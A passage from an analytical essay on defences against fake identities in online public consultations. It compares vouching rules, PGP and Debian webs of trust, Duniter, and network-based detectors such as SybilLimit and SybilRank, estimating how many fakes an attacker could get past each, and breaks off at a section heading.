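These schemes differ most in how much damage one bad voucher can do.

| | Vouch | arXiv | Minnesota | Canada since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can vouch | People with write access | Authors with enough recent papers | Registered voters in the precinct | Voters with documents at the same polling station |
| Cap per voucher | None built in | None stated | 8 | 1 |
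| Penalty for a bad vouch | None built in | arXiv can suspend the right to endorse | Prosecution | Prosecution |
| Expiry | None, until someone edits the list | None stated, but arXiv can revoke it | Covers one registration | Covers one election |
| Spread | To every project that imports the list | Within one field | None | None |

If people who were vouched for can't vouch for others, the number of fakes is at most

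*k* × *m*

where *k* is the cap and *m* is the number of real people willing to vouch falsely. Take the hypothetical developer who needs 500 fake residents to win $40,000. Under Minnesota's cap, the developer would have to recruit 63 residents and could pay each of them up to about $625. Under Canada's cap, it would take 500 residents at no more than $78.70 each. Without a cap, a single corrupt resident would be enough. At a polling station somebody also has to turn up for each vote, which an online consultation can't count on.

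With a penalty, someone who vouches falsely risks losing more than time and goodwill. Few people would swear eight false oaths for $625 if they expected prosecutors to trace them. Vouch is the least equipped to penalize false vouching because its file has no field for who vouched, although a project's history may show it. arXiv can suspend an endorser's right to endorse, but some endorsers may never need that right again.

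Expiry matters because people change and accounts change hands. A Vouch entry, like an invitation to Lobsters, would remain in place after the account was stolen. A voter's oath is less likely to become outdated because it covers only where somebody lives on one day.

Sharing lists between projects also spreads their mistakes. If fifty projects import a list, one careless vouch lets the newcomer into all of them, and one unfair denouncement can lock somebody out of all of them. The ban on antonmedv's links applied only on Lobsters, but with shared lists, a dispute like his could get a programmer shut out of projects whose maintainers had never seen the original argument.

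### People who know nobody

Vouching at the polls helps people who lack documents, and everyone else can vote without it. On arXiv it is now close to a requirement for newcomers, which mostly burdens those without contacts. An independent researcher complained to arXiv about this in January 2026 and published the exchange as an *Open Letter* (2026). The researcher had disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv answered, "we cannot make exceptions". The letter proposes that arXiv hold such papers in a provisional state until its staff have reviewed them. That would be fairer to outsiders but would add work for the people the rule was meant to relieve.

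arXiv's answer to such complaints is that an endorser need not be a friend. Each paper's page has a link that shows which of its authors can endorse, and a newcomer can send one of them the manuscript. However, arXiv also tells newcomers not to write to many endorsers at once, and a busy professor has little reason to open a stranger's paper when so many are machine-written. Its other answer is that people who fail to find an endorser can publish on their own website or submit to a journal. A commenter on Hacker News, mindcrime, found the rule distressing for researchers outside universities and still thought it was probably worth the price.

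Other archives have the same difficulty. engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineering, reports that much of its machine-written material comes from self-described independent researchers who may not be real people. A rule aimed at them also affects real independent researchers. PhilSci-Archive, for philosophy of science, exempts current and former faculty, postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and earlier contributors, so only outsiders need an endorsement. Endorsers confirm only that they have briefly examined the submission, which makes an endorsement easier to get but less informative.

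With Vouch, a maintainer can let a newcomer in by vouching for them after reading what they wrote. The mrfr account passed a similar check, a written application, on Kingsbury's server. A project can also admit everyone it hasn't denounced, but then a denounced user can return under a new name.

In Canada, the government defended abolishing vouching by pointing out that voters could choose from dozens of accepted documents. Critics replied that few of these show an address, and that students, people in care homes, homeless people and residents of First Nations reserves often lack one that does. The attestation amendment partly met that objection. A government can't tell people to go elsewhere, as arXiv reasonably can, because there is no other election to vote in and usually no other consultation on the same rule.

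The exception for care-home staff helps people whose only contacts may be the staff. A city could give librarians or shelter workers the same power to vouch for residents in a consultation. But attackers would most like to bribe a worker who can vouch for any number of people, so the city would need to record every vouch and check a sample.

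## Webs of trust: PGP, Debian and Duniter

In those schemes, insiders endorse every newcomer directly. A web of trust also lets a member accept a stranger whom only a friend of a friend knows. The best-known web of trust developed around PGP, an email encryption program released in 1991.

### What a key signature asserts

PGP gives each user a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with Blake's public key, but only his private key can decrypt it. Before Alice writes to him, she has to know that the public key under his name is really his. If Chloe has published her own key under his name, she can read Alice's message, encrypt it again with Blake's real key and send it on without Alice or Blake noticing.

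To prevent this, users sign one another's keys to vouch that each key belongs to the person named on it. GnuPG's *Key Management*, a handbook chapter for a free program compatible with PGP, distinguishes a key's validity from trust in its owner. A key is *valid* if it belongs to the person it names. Its owner is *trusted* if Alice thinks that person checks other people's keys properly before signing them. Alice sets each owner's trust level herself (unknown, none, marginal or full) and keeps it private.

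By default, GnuPG treats a key as valid if it meets two conditions:

- Alice signed it herself, or one fully trusted person did, or three marginally trusted people did. The signers' own keys must be valid too.
- The chain of signatures from Alice to the key has at most five steps.

The handbook's example requires two marginal signatures instead of three and has a lower limit of three steps. Alice has signed Blake's and Dharma's keys. Blake has signed Chloe's, and Dharma has signed Chloe's and Francis's. Chloe has signed Elena's and Francis's, and Elena has signed Geoff's. Which strangers Alice can accept depends on whom she trusts.

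| Alice trusts | Chloe | Francis | Elena | Geoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dharma fully | valid | valid | no | no |
| Blake and Dharma marginally | valid | one signature short | no | no |
| Chloe and Dharma marginally | one signature short | one signature short | no | no |
| Blake, Chloe and Dharma marginally | valid | valid | one signature short | no |
| Blake, Chloe and Elena fully | valid | valid | valid | no |

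In the third row, Chloe's signature on Francis's key doesn't count because Chloe's own key isn't valid yet. In the last row, Geoff's key isn't valid because it is four steps from Alice's. The handbook wrongly left Dharma's key out of the valid keys in that row. Klassen (2022) pointed out that Alice had signed it herself, so it is valid whether or not she trusts Dharma to vouch for others.

Dharma would get a different table from Alice's. Having separate tables protects PGP from an attacker who makes thousands of keys that sign one another, because none of those signatures count until Alice decides to trust the signers. A public body, however, needs one list of participants for everybody, so it would have to choose whom to trust, as Alice does. PGP later added a way to delegate trust, so that an organisation's members can accept everybody its head accepts. The Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of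 Trust* warns that an attacker then needs to compromise only the key at the top.

### How many keys joined the core

PGP users publish their keys and the signatures on them to public key servers. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) analysed a copy of the servers' database from December 2009.

| | Keys | Share of all keys |
|---|---|---|
| On the key servers | 2,725,504 | 100% |
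| Valid, with a signature given or received | 325,410 | 12% |
| In the largest connected core | about 45,000 | 1.6% |

In the core, a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other. The core had grown from 3,100 keys in 1996, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*. Its 1.6% share of the keys understates how many active users joined, because the servers never delete anything and about half a million of the keys had expired or been withdrawn by their owners. Leaving those out raises the share to only about 2%.

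Even inside the core, most keys had only one or two signatures, too few to be accepted under the rule about three marginally trusted signers. From an average key in the core, about 5,000 others were more than five steps away.

GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* attributes such difficulties to social rather than technical problems. PGP's users cared enough about privacy to install encryption software, yet few collected the signatures they needed. A city should not expect residents who only want to object to a rezoning to do better.

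### Tired signers

The handbook advises people who need more signatures to attend a key-signing party, where participants check one another's identity documents and sign keys afterwards. In *What defines an identity?* (2014), Gunnar Wolf, a developer of the Linux system Debian, describes a party at Debian's 2005 conference in Finland. Over 200 people stood in line for two hours, passing their passports back and forth. By the end "nobody was checking anything anymore", and everybody relied on somebody else to raise the alarm.

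At the following year's party, in Oaxtepec, Mexico, Martin Krafft switched partway through from his German identity card to one from the Transnational Republic, which no government recognises. According to Krafft (2006), up to 120 people saw the card and about one in ten noticed. He had done the same at two earlier events with similar results.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the card showed Krafft's real name and many of the people who accepted it already knew him. One participant had silently marked the keys he would not sign, so more people may have noticed than spoke up. Krafft replied that many people never sign any keys after a party, which would make the number of missing signatures misleading too. Another developer, Manoj Srivastava, called the experiment an act of bad faith in Debian's *Please revoke your signatures from Martin Kraff's keys* (2006). Steve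 Langasek answered that the nine in ten signers who had raised no objection deserved the outrage more.

Langasek had the better argument, because a real impostor would not have confessed. Requiring three signatures works only if three careless signers are hard to find. If nine in ten people miss a strange ID card, an impostor at a keysigning party of 120 will find three within minutes.

### Copied keys and junk signatures

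The next failure came from how people looked up keys, not from careless signing. Every PGP key has a 40-character fingerprint, but people often used only the last eight characters. Only about 4.3 billion such endings exist, few enough for a computer to produce a new key with the same ending as an existing one. Evil32's *Check Your GPG Fingerprints* describes doing this for the entire core to show the danger. Somebody else then uploaded the copies to the key servers. The Register (2016) reported fake keys for Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and one estimate of 20,000 fakes in all. The researchers later revoked the copies.

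The failure was in the key look-up, not in the web of trust. A user who checked for a chain of signatures would have rejected the fakes, because no real member had signed them. But anyone who fetched a key by its short code and skipped that check could have encrypted a message to the wrong person.

In 2019 somebody flooded PGP's record of vouches with junk signatures. The key servers let anyone attach a signature to anyone else's key, and their designers had made deletion practically impossible so that no government could censor them. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, one of two main victims, reports in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that his key had collected about 55,000 junk signatures and grown to 17 megabytes. Checking one of his signatures on a piece of software took 145 seconds of computing instead of less than one. The flood made a genuine key unusable, though it never made anybody accept a false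 one. Neal (2019), writing for the developers of a rival program, concluded that nobody could stop such floods without redesigning the servers.

The repair removed much of PGP's public web of trust. By default, GnuPG began to ignore all signatures from key servers, and a newer server that Gillmor recommended doesn't distribute other people's signatures at all. Arch Linux, another Linux distribution, relied on such signatures to check its packagers' keys, and anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) reports that dropping them broke its chain of trust. A victim who makes a new key has to collect every signature again, and the attacker can then flood the new key too. *A Protocol for Solving Certificate Poisoning for the OpenPGP Keyserver Network* (Wolf and Ortega-Arjona, 2024) proposes that servers pass on a signature only if the key's owner has approved it. Any public body that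 records vouches would need the same rule. Without it, an opponent could give a resident many vouches from obvious fakes, and moderators might ban the resident for them.

Werner Koch, GnuPG's principal author, had already given up on the web of trust. According to a 2019 comment on the Linux news site LWN, he considered it "inherently broken" and thought that only geeks could understand it and that its signatures publicly reveal who met whom and when.

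### Why Debian's web still works

Debian's volunteers have signed one another's keys for more than twenty years. A developer can upload software that ends up on other people's machines, so the project has to know which key belongs to whom. Wolf and González Quiroga judge a plain web of trust insufficient for this in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*. Debian keeps its own official collection of keys, which held 909 keys when Wolf and Ortega-Arjona counted them.

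Applicants to Debian traditionally needed two developers to sign their key, or one for the lesser role of maintainer (Edge 2020, *Key signing in the pandemic era*). The signatures satisfy only one check, as applicants must also show a record of work, and people at Debian's Front Desk decide whether to accept the key.

Debian's guidance told members never to sign the key of somebody they hadn't met. When the pandemic stopped conferences, Enrico Zini pointed out in Debian's *Keysigning in times of COVID-19* (2020) that the project formally required only a signature, and each developer chose how to check the owner's identity. Debian then stopped expecting members to meet before signing. Several members can now endorse a key because they have worked with its owner, and the project accepts pseudonyms in some circumstances.

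This helped people who could not travel, but weakened the protection against duplicate identities. One participant on the Debian (2020) mailing list worried about an attacker who earns a reputation through good work, ruins it and starts again under a new key. The same person argued for tying keys to legal identities because everyone has only one. A commenter on LWN (2020) added that Debian gives each person one vote when electing its officers, and that somebody who has built one contributor's record can build the next more easily. Others replied that they learn far more about a person from months of shared work than from a glance at a passport.

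Both sides have a point, because they are defending against different threats. Shared work is good evidence of competence, but it barely helps establish whether two contributors are the same person.

Debian can tolerate that gap because its roughly one thousand members see one another's work, would all suffer from a malicious upload, and can ask someone to re-examine a doubtful case. Its keyring maintainers can also remove a key from the official collection, which nobody could do on the public key servers. An agency that serves 17 million residents and has a two-month comment period has none of these advantages.

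### One name or one account

PGP does not guarantee that each person has only one key. A signature certifies that a key belongs to a name, and one person may have several keys and several names. GnuPG's handbook suggests separate identities for a job and for political activism, since colleagues and fellow activists may not know each other. Ulrich and colleagues found that many people had more than one key, and did not treat this as a sign of attack. If a city counted comments by PGP key, a person with three properly signed keys could be counted three times without breaking any rule.

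Duniter, a system for running cryptocurrencies, tries to promise more. Its first currency, Ğ1, pays every member a daily "universal dividend" of newly created money, so a person with two accounts would be paid twice. Duniter's *Web of trust* defines an identity as a living person uniquely tied to one key. The developers refuse to rely on state documents because that would give governments control and could exclude homeless people and others without papers.

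Members vouch for one another by issuing certifications, and their licence allows this only for people they know well enough. Duniter's *Deep-dive into the Web of Trust* sets out the rules for Ğ1:

- A newcomer needs certifications from five members, and drops out if the number later falls below five.
- Certifications expire after two years, and members have to renew their membership every year.
- A member can issue one certification every five days and have at most 100 in force.
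- At least 80% of the established members, called referents, must be within five steps of the newcomer. In a web of 2,590 people, a referent is somebody who has given and received at least five certifications.

Duniter uses the distance rule to address Douceur's point that a few fakes can vouch for any number of others. Fakes can certify more fakes, but each new layer is one step further from the real members, and the software rejects layers that are too far away. The number of possible layers depends on how close the colluders are to the referents. The middle column below follows Duniter's formula for a group of five, which assumes 50 certifications each because people know about 50 others on average. Colluders have no reason to stop at 50, so the last column applies the formula to the limit of 100.

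| Steps from the colluders to 80% of referents | Most fakes, 50 certifications each | Most fakes, 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 95 |
| 3 | 495 | 1,995 |
| 2 | 4,995 | 39,995 |
| 1 | 49,995 | 799,995 |

### What five colluders can do

In *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, Isenmann (2025) studied the same question without the time limits. The most efficient attack uses as few of the colluders' certifications as possible. After the first few fakes, each new one receives one certification from a real colluder and four from earlier fakes. Five colluders with all 500 of their certifications unused can therefore create 490 fakes in the first layer, and each later layer can be up to 96 times as large as the one before. Isenmann puts the worst case at about 20 billion fakes (with all 500 certifications unused, the formula gives twice that). The worst case would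 require every referent to have certified all the colluders, which is impossible if people certify only those they know.

Isenmann then simulated a simpler attack on the real Ğ1 web of April 2020, which had 2,590 members. Each of 100,000 random groups of five members certified as many fake accounts as it could, and each set of five fakes did the same until the distance rule stopped them. Most groups created about 100 fakes, but a few reached about 1,500, which would have given five people more than a third of all accounts.

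These numbers could be too low, since Isenmann calls the simulated strategy inefficient and real attackers would recruit well-connected members instead of random ones. A large group of fakes could also qualify as referents and push honest members beyond the distance limit. However, the simulation ignores the five-day wait, which slows attackers. Five colluders who all certify the same fakes can add only one every five days, so 100 fakes would take more than 16 months. In a two-month comment period they could add about 13, unless they had started beforehand.

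A hundred stolen dividends hardly matter to a currency, and Duniter says it leaves small frauds to the community. Fraud on that scale matters more in a consultation. If each group of five colluders can create 100 fakes, the developer who needs 500 fake residents would have to recruit 25 colluders and could pay each about $1,570, compared with $625 under Minnesota's cap on vouching. Duniter requires five vouchers where Minnesota requires one, but each Duniter member can vouch 100 times, and fakes can vouch too. The five-day wait protects a short consultation more than the five-voucher requirement does.

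A person can also get a second Duniter account without accomplices. Suppose five colleagues know a woman by her legal name and five fellow activists know her by another. Each group can honestly certify somebody it knows well, and neither can tell that the other has certified the same woman. The distance rule and the ranking of accounts by their place in a network would probably not expose her, since people who really know her have certified both accounts.

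The limits on fakes also slow down honest newcomers because, as Isenmann notes, five friends introducing a sixth look the same under the rules as five attackers. Duniter designed Ğ1 for about a million members, but it had 2,590 after three years. A homeless resident can join without papers, but only if five members already know them well enough to certify them. To remain a member, they need five more certifications whenever those lapse.

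## Finding fake accounts from the shape of a network

Duniter's distance rule measures how far a newcomer is from established members. Other methods look for a bottleneck in the whole network of vouches or friendships. Attack edges (links between fake accounts and real people) are hard to get, so a thousand fakes might have only a handful of them, while a thousand real people usually have many links to the rest of the community.

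Yu (2011) points out in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* that finding the bottleneck splits the network into two regions but doesn't show which one contains the real accounts. To tell them apart, a method has to start from somebody already known to be real.

### Why a score needs a starting point

Cheng and Friedman proved this point for reputation scores in general in a 2005 theorem, which Prost cites. The theorem rules out symmetric methods, which score people only by the pattern of links, so swapping two people's names would only swap their scores.

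Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, describes an attack on symmetric methods, which score accounts only by their position in the network. Suppose Maria has the highest score in a network of 1,000 people. An attacker creates a fake twin for every member and links the twins in the same pattern. A symmetric method has to give Maria and her twin the same score, so the attacker controls a top account. If trust instead spreads outward from a chosen seed, such as Maria, copying the network gains the attacker nothing, because trust can reach the twins only over attack edges, the links between real and fake accounts.

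A seed doesn't help if trust can spread from it to any number of accounts. Ruderman's example is a rule that accepts everyone within a fixed number of steps of the seed, without a cap like Duniter's on how many people each member can certify.

ERC-8004, a recent standard that lets people register AI agents on a blockchain and lets other users rate them, had neither a seed nor a cap. Owners may not rate their own agents, but little stops them from doing so from another address. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains up to May 2026. They flagged 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% of the reviewers on the three blockchains as coordinated fakes. Faking or ruining a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on one blockchain and less than half a cent on the others. The reviewers were blockchain addresses, so the study does not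 measure how well AI agents befriend people.

### Advogato's limited supply of trust

Advogato, a website for free-software developers, put a seeded method into practice in 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site used the certifications to decide who could post articles. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, the draft thesis of the site's founder, describes the method as a flow through a network:

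- Each account has a capacity that shrinks with its distance from the seed. According to Ruderman, the seed had 800 units, accounts one or two steps away had 200, and accounts three steps away had 50.
- Trust flows from the seed along the certifications. An account that receives trust keeps one unit and can pass on the rest, up to its capacity minus one.
- The software finds the largest possible flow and accepts every account that has kept a unit.

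If *C* is the set of real members who have certified a fake, and *c* is a member's capacity, the number of accepted fakes is at most

the sum of (*c* − 1) over all members of *C*

A careless member three steps from the seed can therefore let in at most 49 fakes, and one next to the seed at most 199, however many the attacker creates.

Each accepted account uses up a unit of trust, so the supply limits the number of real members too. A public body would have to guess the turnout in advance to set the supply. Levien also acknowledges that a new certification can push out someone the site had already accepted, although it never reduces the total number accepted.

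In the post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Ruderman pointed out a flaw in the proof. Capacity depends on distance from the seed, and an attacker can shorten distances. Suppose the attacker fools one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members, each with a capacity of 1. With those capacities, the formula allows at most 399 fakes. If the well-placed member certifies a fake, and that fake certifies the 400 distant members, they move closer to the seed and their capacities rise to 25. The limit is then 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999. A reader commented that an attacker might not be able to choose whom real members certify. Ruderman replied that the attack needs them to certify only fakes, and the reader agreed.

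Levien reported very little spam or trolling among more than 1,000 active members, but called this evidence anecdotal. Members were not especially careful about whom they certified. Somebody opened a fake account called "rms", the initials of Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, and Ruderman counted 288 members who had certified it as a Master. One of them suspected that the account was not Stallman's but certified it anyway, because he thought Stallman deserved the credit.

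### Routes that merge

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) is designed to work without a central operator. It uses a variant of the random walk, a path that moves from member to member by picking a random link at each step. In SybilGuard, each member decides in advance which outgoing link will follow each incoming link, and no two incoming links share an outgoing one. Two paths that reach a member over the same link therefore follow the same links from then on.

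Every member sends out a route of a fixed length *w*, about 2,000 steps in a network of a million. One member accepts another if their routes cross, as the routes of two real members nearly always do. A fake's route has to cross an attack edge first. All the routes that cross the same attack edge merge into one path, and they differ only in how many steps they have left. Since there are at most *w* possibilities, and each admits one account, *g* attack edges admit at most

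*g* × *w*

fakes. In a simulated network of a million members, that meant about 2,000 fakes for each attack edge.

*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced this to about 10. Each member sends out many short routes instead of one long one, and the number of routes grows with the square root of the number of links in the network. Each route need only be long enough that its end point reveals almost nothing about where it began, which took 10 to 20 steps in three real networks. One member accepts another if a route from each ends on the same link. Each member also limits how many accounts it accepts through any one final link, so that a route that strays among the fakes cannot admit them all.

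The number of fakes per attack edge grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. An attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges for fakes to outnumber real members in the simulated network, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can reduce the number of fakes per attack edge to zero, because a few fakes behind each edge do not change the network's shape enough to detect.

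The guarantee depends on routes spreading quickly among the network's genuine members. Researchers have disagreed about whether they do in actual social networks, sometimes using the same data. Yu traces much of the disagreement to whether researchers first remove members with fewer than five links, as the SybilLimit experiments did. In some networks, that removes more than half the members. Yu answers that people with few links can still use the system by adopting a regular member's judgements, but other members won't count their votes. This is a minor inconvenience in a file-storage network, but in a public consultation it would exclude people with few connections from the count.

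### Votes as flow and trust as a short walk

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) applies the idea to counting votes with a system called SumUp. It collects votes as a flow through the network towards one trusted collector. Most links can carry only one vote, but links near the collector can carry more because many votes have to pass through them. With high probability, SumUp counts no more bogus votes than there are attack edges.

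This is the tightest limit among these methods, but it applies to each link, not to each person. A real resident with ten friends in the network could create nine fake accounts and cast ten votes, one over each friendship. The friends would not have been careless, since the resident is a real person they know.

SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), designed for companies that can see their whole network, ranks accounts from least to most suspicious. Staff first check some accounts by hand and divide a fixed amount of trust among the real ones. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends, so that after round *i* account *v* has

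*T*ᵢ(*v*) = the sum, over all friends *u* of *v*, of *T*ᵢ₋₁(*u*) / (number of *u*'s friends)

The process stops after roughly log *n* rounds, where *n* is the number of accounts. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

The method has to stop early because trust per friend eventually evens out across all accounts, real and fake. In Cao and colleagues' example, one attack edge connects five real accounts to four fakes, and two of the real accounts start with 324 units of trust each. After four rounds, the real accounts have 30 to 48 units per friend and the fakes have 5 to 18. The real account with 30 is the one that befriended a fake. After more than 50 rounds, all nine accounts have about 27 units per friend, so the ranking no longer separates real accounts from fakes.

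If attack edges are spread at random, the number of fakes that outrank real accounts grows at most in proportion to *g* × log *n*. Dividing by the number of friends stops fakes from gaining rank by befriending one another. It also means a real person with three friends should score about as well as one with 300.

### Tuenti, Renren and Facebook

Cao and colleagues, one of whom worked at Tuenti, tested SybilRank on that social network, then Spain's largest, with 11 million accounts. Tuenti had 14 employees who inspected accounts that users had reported, of which only about 5% were fake. The researchers inspected 2,000 accounts at the bottom of SybilRank's ranking, and all were fake. They estimated from samples that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake. Staff could check those 200,000 in about 570 hours, while finding as many fakes through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

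Among accounts ranked above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to fakes that had made many real friends. They did not publish how many fakes the method missed because Tuenti kept that figure confidential. Tuenti admitted members only by invitation, so almost every fake had at least one link, to its inviter. Most of the fakes SybilRank found were spammers. The test shows that SybilRank can find fakes made in bulk with little effort, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find carefully maintained ones.

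*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users, by researchers and a Renren employee. Cao and colleagues, who discuss an earlier report of this work, say that its sample of 660,000 fakes did not form close groups and that about 70% of the fakes it detected had no links to other fakes. Each had made friends directly with real users. If every fake has several attack edges of its own, there is no bottleneck between the fake and real accounts. Prost reports that Schoenebeck and colleagues later showed that methods that look for a bottleneck fail against such attacks at the edge of the network.

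For *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 scripted accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. About a fifth of the strangers they first approached accepted their friend requests, and the rate reached 80% among people who shared enough friends with the fake account. In all, the accounts made just over 3,000 friends. Cao and colleagues report that Facebook's automatic defences caught only 20% of the fake accounts, and that users had flagged almost all of those.

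Even where fake accounts cluster, a cluster is weak evidence that its accounts are fake. Viswanath and colleagues showed in 2010 that the existing methods all work by finding a closely connected community around a trusted member. Real people form such communities too, so a method may reject a group of real people who mostly know one another. An attacker can also place attack edges close to the trusted member. Yu replied that an attacker can target a few members this way but not everybody, so most members remain protected if each makes their own judgements. *Sok* (Alvisi, Clement and Panconesi, 2013) connected these defences to the theory of random walks and identified a community-detection method with a provable guarantee.

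Later systems added information about how people behave. Íntegro first predicts which real users are likely to accept fakes as friends, then reduces the trust that flows through them. Boshmaf (2016) reports that at Tuenti, which by then had 15 million active users, the accounts Íntegro flagged were up to ten times as likely to be fake as those SybilRank flagged. Íntegro's share of fakes cannot exceed 100%, so where the gap was tenfold, at most 10% of the accounts SybilRank flagged can have been fake, far below the 90% in the first test.

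Facebook's SybilEdge, described in *Friend or Faux* (2020), detects fake accounts by looking at whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond, since they respond differently to fakes and real users. Even for accounts that had sent only a few requests, it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user over 90% of the time. This signal would presumably weaken if AI agents became as good as real people at making friends.

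Prost proposes judging each account by its weakest signal, so that a fake with many friends would still need good scores on its other signals. In simulations with invented data, this lowered the rank of networks of fakes, but it also made the ranking less accurate about the quality of honest participants' work.

### From 50 attack edges to 5,000

Suppose a consultation uses a network of one million real members, and an attacker has 50 attack edges. The attacker then uses AI agents to befriend people and increases that number to 5,000. The table applies each method's approximate limit per attack edge.

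| Method | Accepted per attack edge | 50 attack edges | 5,000 attack edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | about 2,000 fakes | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| SybilLimit | about 10 fakes | 500 | 50,000 |
| SumUp | about 1 bogus vote | 50 | 5,000 |

The number of accepted fakes grows in proportion to the number of attack edges, so it rises a hundredfold in each row. Under SybilLimit, 50,000 fakes would still be only about one in twenty accepted accounts, but most members of a large network never comment. If 5,000 real members and all the fakes each commented once, fakes would write 9% of the comments with 50 attack edges and 91% with 5,000 attack edges.

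SybilLimit cannot detect the change because it has no information about which links are attack edges or how many there are. On average, the share of a real member's routes that reach fake accounts is at most *g* × *w* / *n*. With routes of 20 steps, this limit rises from 0.1% to 10%, but the member can't tell which routes are affected. The program would run normally and accept 50,000 fakes without violating its guarantee.

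The 5,000 friendships might cost only about $220. The Facebook accounts made about 30 friends each in eight weeks, so at that rate an attacker would need about 170 accounts, each costing $1.30, as the agent-run accounts did in the earlier example. The developer who wanted 500 fake residents would need only 50 attack edges under SybilLimit, and could pay up to $787 for each and still profit. Under SumUp, the developer would need 500 edges and could pay at most $78.70 for each, the same as under Canada's limit of one vouch per voter.

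These figures assume that a link is as easy to get as a Facebook friendship. Links in SybilLimit are harder to get because two friends have to agree on a secret key outside the system, for example in person, which an agent could not do by itself. Cao and colleagues also suggest using only strong relationships, and Yu proposes identifying them from video calls, regular written chats and conversations about personal matters. An AI agent can now keep up regular chats about personal matters with many people at once, so at least that part of Yu's test is much weaker.

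### An agency has no map of its residents

All these methods need a network, and a public body usually has only a list of names. The emails about gas heaters sent to the South Coast air district did not show which senders knew one another. An agency could ask residents to name their friends, or ask a social media company for the information. Either way, the government would learn who associates with whom to decide whose opinions to count. Yu's way of finding strong relationships would be more intrusive, because somebody would have to examine people's private calls and messages.

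Some designs work without a central map of the network. In SybilGuard and SybilLimit, each member knows only their own friends, and systems such as BrightID build a network specifically for checking identities. But in SybilLimit, as in PGP, each member decides for themselves who is real. If an agency adopted the decisions of a few trusted members, an attacker could concentrate attack edges (links between real and fake accounts) around them. Yu warned that targeted attacks would succeed against this arrangement.

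New residents would have trouble even if the agency had a complete map. Before running SybilRank on Tuenti, Cao and colleagues set aside the newest accounts, because real newcomers have so few friends that the method would mistake them for fakes. An agency running a two-month consultation could not wait, as Tuenti could, for newcomers to make friends.

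## Proof of personhood by meetings and timed tests

A resident who has just moved to a city may know nobody who could vouch for them. Some proof-of-personhood schemes instead rely only on the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. Others require a person's full attention at a set time, on the theory that nobody can take two hard tests at once. Both follow Douceur's rule that everyone must be tested at the same time.

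### Doors that close at the same moment

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) develops the pseudonym party, an idea that Bryan Ford, a computer scientist in Lausanne, first published with a colleague in 2008. People gather in a lobby or a fenced-off area before a deadline. Organisers then close the entrances, and people leave one at a time, each showing a code on their phone for an organiser to scan. Each scan gives the attendee one anonymous token, which lasts until the next party. Nobody shows identification, and people can wear masks. When someone uses the token on a website, the site receives only a nullifier, which lets it detect a second use of the token.

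The organisers publish the list of tokens, and anyone who attended can compare its length with the crowd they saw. A few dozen people can watch one another and sign the list together. Hundreds need a closed lobby, and thousands need barriers, guards and several scanning lines, with many people filming. If several towns hold parties, they all have to shut their doors at the same moment. Noon in one country is 3 a.m. in another, so Ford suggests splitting the world into three groups of about eight time zones. A few determined people near a boundary could then collect two tokens.

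The organisers are a bigger danger. They could add fake attendees to the list, or report a party that never took place and back it up with AI-generated video. Ford proposes a lottery that secretly sends volunteers from other towns to attend, film and report afterwards. Dishonest organisers would then have to bribe or intimidate nearly every stranger who turned up. The design is sensible, but Ford argues from first principles and has no record of events to show whether it would work.

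### Encointer's gatherings

Encointer, a Swiss non-profit association, has held such meetings since 2022. It helps communities run local currencies that pay new money to everyone who attends a meeting. Participants meet in small groups at the same time and confirm one another's presence. Attending once shows that a person exists, and attending many meetings in a row makes it more likely that they have only one account.

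HackerNoon's *How Local Digital Currencies Are Created and Governed by Their Communities*, a reprint of Encointer's white paper, assumes that people who want more than one payment per round will collude, as will people willing to lose money to wreck the system. According to the paper, the scheme is secure if most of the established participants at every gathering are honest. That is demanding for small groups. If a fifth of the established participants colluded and the software assigned them to groups of five at random, about 6% of the groups would have a dishonest majority that could confirm people who never came.

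Encointer's first currency, the Leu, started in Zurich in May 2022. It held gatherings every ten days and paid 22 Leu to each person who attended. Schädler (2023), in *Actor analysis of Leu, a blockchain-based UBI complimentary currency*, reports that attendance fell below ten after the initial rush and settled at about 30 once the payment doubled. About 20 people came nearly every time. Schädler also interviewed twelve people involved with the currency, and the problems raised included difficulty getting to the meetings.

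Encointer reports that the Zurich community had 155 verified attendees at its peak but only seven by mid-2025, after Encointer stopped developing it in 2024 to save money. Over the same period, it says, a community in Dar es Salaam grew to more than 110, and a new one in Zaria, Nigeria, drew over 20 people to a gathering. In Dar es Salaam, verified attendees could also claim a small cryptocurrency payment that covered roughly a day's living expenses. People seem to keep coming when the money matters to them, but that might also make it profitable to hire attendees. The money did less for civic participation, as turnout in the Dar es Salaam community's votes fell from about 34% to about 20%.

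### BrightID's calls and Proof of Humanity's videos

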